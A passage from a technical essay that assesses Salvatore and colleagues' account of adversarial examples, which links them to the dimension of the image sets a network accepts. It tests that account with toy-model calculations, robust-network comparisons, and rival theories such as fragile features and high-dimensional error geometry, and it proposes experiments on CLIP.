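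- **Directions in which the ellipsoid is flat.** There are D − d of these. The image has to travel the whole way along each of them, which adds (D − d)/6 on average.
- **Directions in which the ellipsoid extends.** Across these d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre. The model treats the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R, the root mean square of its half-axes. The image only has to travel the part of √(d/6) that exceeds R.

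Together these give

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The paper draws the half-axes at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With d = 20 and D = 3,072, the first term is 509 and the second is zero. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero, and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

The paper's text gives distances of about 500 and about 50. The first agrees with the formula but the second doesn't, because the ball is a poor approximation of the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Many of the half-axes are much shorter than 19.3, and a random image usually extends past the ellipsoid along those axes. The distance to the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself is about 52, so the paper's 50 probably comes from its numerical simulation. The distance does drop a lot, but by less than the formula predicts.

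The formula also shows how much depends on the size of the set.

| Dimensions of the set | Half-axes | Average squared distance from a random image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 to 30 | 509 |
| 3,072 | 6 to 30 | about 52 |
| 3,072 | all 1 | 468 |
| 3,072 | all 21 | 2.6 |

The last three sets all have the maximum dimension, but their distances differ by a factor of almost 200. In this model, a flat set with few dimensions is always far from a typical image, however large it is, while a set with many dimensions can be close or far. Shrinking the set in every direction could therefore move it away from most images without lowering its dimension. This weakens the conclusion that robustness requires a lower dimension, even in the model meant to support it.

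Taken literally, the measured dimensions also don't bring the set close enough for attacks to reach it. A flat set that extends infinitely in 3,000 of 3,072 directions would be at an average squared distance of 72/6 = 12, four times the maximum an 8/255 attack can cover. For CLIP at full size, the same calculation with 135,000 of 150,528 directions gives a squared distance of about 2,590. A 4/255 attack can cover at most 37, yet in practice it nearly always succeeds.

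Salvatore and colleagues could fairly reply that their CLIP estimates are lower bounds, so the true dimension may be higher. But if it is 150,528, the first term of the formula is zero and the distance depends only on the size of the set, which the PR doesn't measure.

### From distance to a successful attack

The squared distance from a random image to the toy ellipsoid with the maximum dimension is about 52. That is small compared with the 512 between two random images, but an attack at 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of at most 3.0. The toy model therefore explains how a set can be fairly close to every image, but not how attacks succeed at the standard budget.

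Measured distances are better evidence. They approach zero for the CIFAR-10 networks with the highest PR, and Salvatore and colleagues found slightly shorter distances when they started their search for "truck" images from photographs. All these distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may not take the shortest route. If a truck image that the network accepts with 90% confidence is within the attack budget of every photograph, every photograph has an adversarial example.

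This is close to restating what an adversarial example is, though. Saying that every photograph has a confidently accepted "truck" image nearby means that a small change can make the network classify the photograph as a truck. The dimension of the set was supposed to explain why such images are nearby, but the toy model doesn't establish that it does.

An attack can also succeed without reaching the perceptual manifold, because it only has to give a wrong label the highest probability, which among ten labels can be much less than 90%. The networks with the lowest PR have perceptual manifolds at a squared distance of about 600 from static, yet even the one with 71% robust accuracy fails on 29% of test photographs, including those it mislabels without an attack. Most successful attacks on these networks presumably end well outside the wrong label's perceptual manifold.

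The mismatch is greater for CLIP. Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a dog" and 0.24 with "a cat". An attack that changes these to 0.25 and 0.26 has succeeded, although both scores are far below 0.6. CLIP would be just as vulnerable to such attacks if no image scored above 0.6.

A definition based on the softmax would have been closer to the one Salvatore and colleagues use for other networks. With CLIP's scale of 100 and ten labels, a prompt gets a probability of 90% when its cosine similarity to the image is about 0.044 higher than that of each of the other nine. The paper doesn't report the distance from ordinary photographs to the set of images accepted under such a definition, which would be directly relevant to attacks.

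### The evidence from robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested their account by comparing 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracy ranging from zero to more than 70%. None of the networks had been trained to have a low PR.

| | Standard network | Most robust networks | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR, averaged over the classes | about 3,000 | about 250 | about 10 |
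| Two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) dimension | at least 500 | about 150 | about 24 |

As robust accuracy rises, the PR falls and the distance from static grows. Samples from robust networks vary much more in some directions than in others, as photographs do. But the directions in which they vary most overlap with those of photographs only slightly more than chance would predict, so the sets have become lower-dimensional without becoming much more like photographs.

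They repeated the comparison on ImageNet with 13 networks and nine classes. They included only networks that label at least 70% of unaltered photographs correctly, to reduce the effect of differences in ordinary accuracy. They measured only the PR to save computation, and they lowered the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. The more robust networks again had a lower PR and a greater distance from static.

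The correlation is clear on both datasets, but robust accuracy and distance both depend on how quickly the network's output changes as the image changes. Adversarial training slows that change, so the two measures should rise together under almost any theory of adversarial examples.

The PR isn't independent either, because a longer search leaves less of the original static in the samples. All three measurements could therefore reflect the same sensitivity. Fort and colleagues used a different definition of dimension and found that it was higher in networks that were more robust to random corruption. This is another reason not to treat a low dimension as the cause of robustness.

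The perceptual manifold can shrink without any change in robustness. Dividing any classifier's outputs by five just before the softmax doesn't change the order of the labels for any image, so exactly the same attacks succeed and the true robust accuracy stays the same. But the network becomes less confident. With two classes, the lead that the winning output needs for a probability of 90% rises from about 2.2 to about 11. The perceptual manifold therefore shrinks, the search has to go further to reach it, and its PR will probably fall.

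Real robust networks tend to be less confident, which may account for some of the measured difference. The ImageNet threshold of 0.8 is above the 60–70% confidence they typically give correctly labelled photographs, so it is especially hard for them to reach. Setting each network's threshold according to its typical confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

One of the 18 networks is a more direct problem for the argument. The PR of its classes ranges from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", and the value for "frog" is as high as the average for the standard network. If a PR that high put the set within the attack budget of every image, an attacker could make the network label any photograph "frog", and the network would be robust only on photographs of frogs, which make up a tenth of the test set. Since its robust accuracy is 43%, at least a third of the test photographs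 must show something else and still resist every attack tried, including attacks towards "frog".

Comparing classes within a single network would also be a better test than comparing networks, because training method, architecture and general sensitivity would all be the same. One could measure how often attacks towards each label succeed and compare this with the PR of that label's set. The paper reports that PR varies widely between classes but doesn't compare it with attack success.

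An experiment could change the dimension directly by training a network to have a lower PR without showing it attacked images. If the network became more robust, that would be much stronger evidence than the present correlation. Salvatore and colleagues say training can reduce the dimension, but they haven't tried to reduce it on purpose.

None of the networks in the comparison is a robust version of CLIP, though such models exist, including TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP. FARE would be especially interesting to test because its training uses no text, so it should lengthen the search for random letters about as much as the search for "a photo of a bedroom". This prediction is uncertain because FARE trains on photographs, while the search starts from static.

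### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

The best-known rival explanation says that attacks exploit real information in photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

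E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ above zero

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, but an attacker could reverse it with tiny changes to the pixels. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. On this account, an attack on a dog photograph replaces the faint signs of a dog with faint signs of a cat.

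Ilyas and colleagues tested this with an ingenious experiment:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a wrong label, such as "cat".
2. Attack the photograph within a small budget until a standard network labels it "cat". It still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

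Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network did surprisingly well at recognizing real cats. If the attacks had only exploited accidental flaws in one network, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
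| Attacked, with a random label for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, with the same wrong label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is the more convincing of the two CIFAR-10 results. With random labels, the attack may add a little of a visible feature that belongs to the new label, and a network can learn from that. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this effect, which Gabriel Goh had measured. When all the dogs have the label "cat", however, a network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats, and would do worse than guessing, which is right 10% of the time.

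The theory also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images attacked with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from those images were the most vulnerable to attacks prepared on the ResNet-50. The size of the accepted set doesn't explain as easily why attacks transfer, because two networks could each accept some images near every photograph as cats, but in unrelated directions.

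Salvatore and colleagues object that useful but fragile features can't explain why a robust network's entire perceptual manifold loses dimensions. This objection is weakened because the PR depends on the length of the search. A network that doesn't respond to faint patterns needs a larger change before it becomes confident, and that alone would lower the PR.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't work on other networks and that a new network can't learn from, and Engstrom and colleagues accept these as "bugs". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes such cases as blind spots of a particular set of weights. A network can evidently have both bugs and fragile features, and fixing the bugs would leave the fragile features in place.

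It is less certain that the explanation applies to CLIP. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built training images that contain mainly the fragile features of an ordinary classifier, and trained other kinds of network on them. One kind used contrastive learning without text, in which the network learns to match two altered copies of the same image. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, the contrastive network reached only 7% of the accuracy it had when trained on ordinary photographs, compared with 65% for a network trained on labels. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network did better, at 43%.

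Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. CLIP's training is contrastive too, but its captions contain much of the information that labels do, so it could resemble either network. The features in this test came from a classifier trained on labels, and CLIP may have fragile features of its own. One could test this by repeating the relabelling experiment with photographs attacked on CLIP and checking whether a new network learns anything from them.

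Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from the features of a robust network and reported that ordinary training on it produced a robust classifier. Li and colleagues found that this classifier had limited robustness under AutoAttack, and that contrastive networks trained on the same kind of data had hardly any. Removing fragile features from the data may therefore not be enough to make a network robust.

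### A few errors in many dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that when there are many dimensions, a very small set of errors can be close to almost every input. This gives another explanation of adversarial examples, which requires neither a large accepted set nor useful hidden features.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points after training on 50 million. An attack still found misclassified points on the sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

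Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error can't be much larger than this, whatever the network. If a network classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the distance is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. The bound comes from the best possible arrangement of the errors, which is a single round cap. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever the poles are placed. A cap that covers even 1% of the surface therefore reaches almost to the equator, which puts it close to most other points.

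With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the limit is only 0.23. The trained networks came close to the limit, so on this task they could become more robust only by making fewer errors.

A simpler network showed how errors this rare arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it makes no errors if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients are within a certain range. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside the range, but their deviations nearly cancelled for a typical point, and the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. An attacker can search for the rare points where the deviations don't cancel. When the same network was trained on 50 million points, all the coefficients were within the range and it had no adversarial examples.

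This result partly supports Salvatore and colleagues by proving, for at least one task, that a set can be close to nearly every input. But the set of errors takes up almost none of the sphere, so closeness to every image is not evidence that a network accepts a large share of the possible images.

Salvatore and colleagues reply that explanations of this type depend on the dimension of the images or of the data, which training can't change, whereas robustness clearly does depend on training. This is a good objection for CLIP. After fine-tuning with FARE, CLIP makes more errors on unaltered ImageNet photographs, yet the errors are further from many of the photographs. CLIP must therefore be well short of any limit set by its error rate, if such a limit exists for photographs, since Gilmer and colleagues prove theirs only for spheres.

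Other explanations focus on how the network responds to many small changes at once. In 2015, Goodfellow and two colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly, so the tiny effects of changing many pixel values add up. This is plausible for CLIP, because closing a gap of 0.05 between two prompts requires each of the 150,528 pixel values to contribute only about 0.0000003. If the same changes had random signs, most of the contributions would cancel and the gap would typically move by about 0.0001. That fits the finding that random noise of the same strength is harmless.

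Salvatore and colleagues point out that this account doesn't explain why multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones. Curvature could explain the difference without contradicting the basic idea, because an attacker can recompute the gradient after each step.

Haldar et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, instead attribute the vulnerability to training that stops before the network has converged in directions away from the data. They report that training for longer, or with a second-order optimiser, which also uses information about curvature, makes networks significantly more robust without training on attacked images. If this holds for larger models, checking whether the PR falls as robustness rises would also be a useful test of the geometric account.

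### What the random letters add

The search reached a cosine of 0.6 for both the random letters and "a photo of a bedroom". If the images that match "bedroom" lie close to static, those that match the random letters probably do too. An image's closeness to the set that matches a prompt therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the prompt means anything.

This is consistent with the image encoder being so sensitive that a search can move an image's vector towards almost any text vector. The prompt would only set the direction of that movement.

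However, the control provides little evidence about attacks on photographs. The search started from static, could change every pixel value by any amount, and aimed for a higher score than any attack needs. The control also doesn't rule out that attacks use fragile but useful features. An attack towards "frog" could rely on faint patterns that real frogs share, even if an attack towards random letters can succeed without such patterns. Fort found that an attack towards one label often carries over to its synonyms, but this doesn't settle the question because the text encoder places synonyms close together anyway.

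Researchers could help decide between the explanations by using random letters as targets for attacks on photographs. They could add several random strings to a list of ordinary labels, then find the smallest perturbation budget that makes each photograph match a chosen string best, and the smallest that makes it match a chosen wrong label best. Similar budgets for the two kinds of target would extend the control's result from static to photographs. Both kinds would need to start similarly far below the best-matching label in cosine similarity, since some strings score higher with every image.

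They could then test the attacked photographs on a second CLIP-style model, trained on different data. If attacks rely on faint patterns that real frogs share, attacks aimed at "frog" should often work on the second model, while attacks aimed at random letters should mostly fail, because photographs contain no patterns associated with those letters. If attacks depend only on how close the accepted sets are, there is no obvious reason for such a difference.
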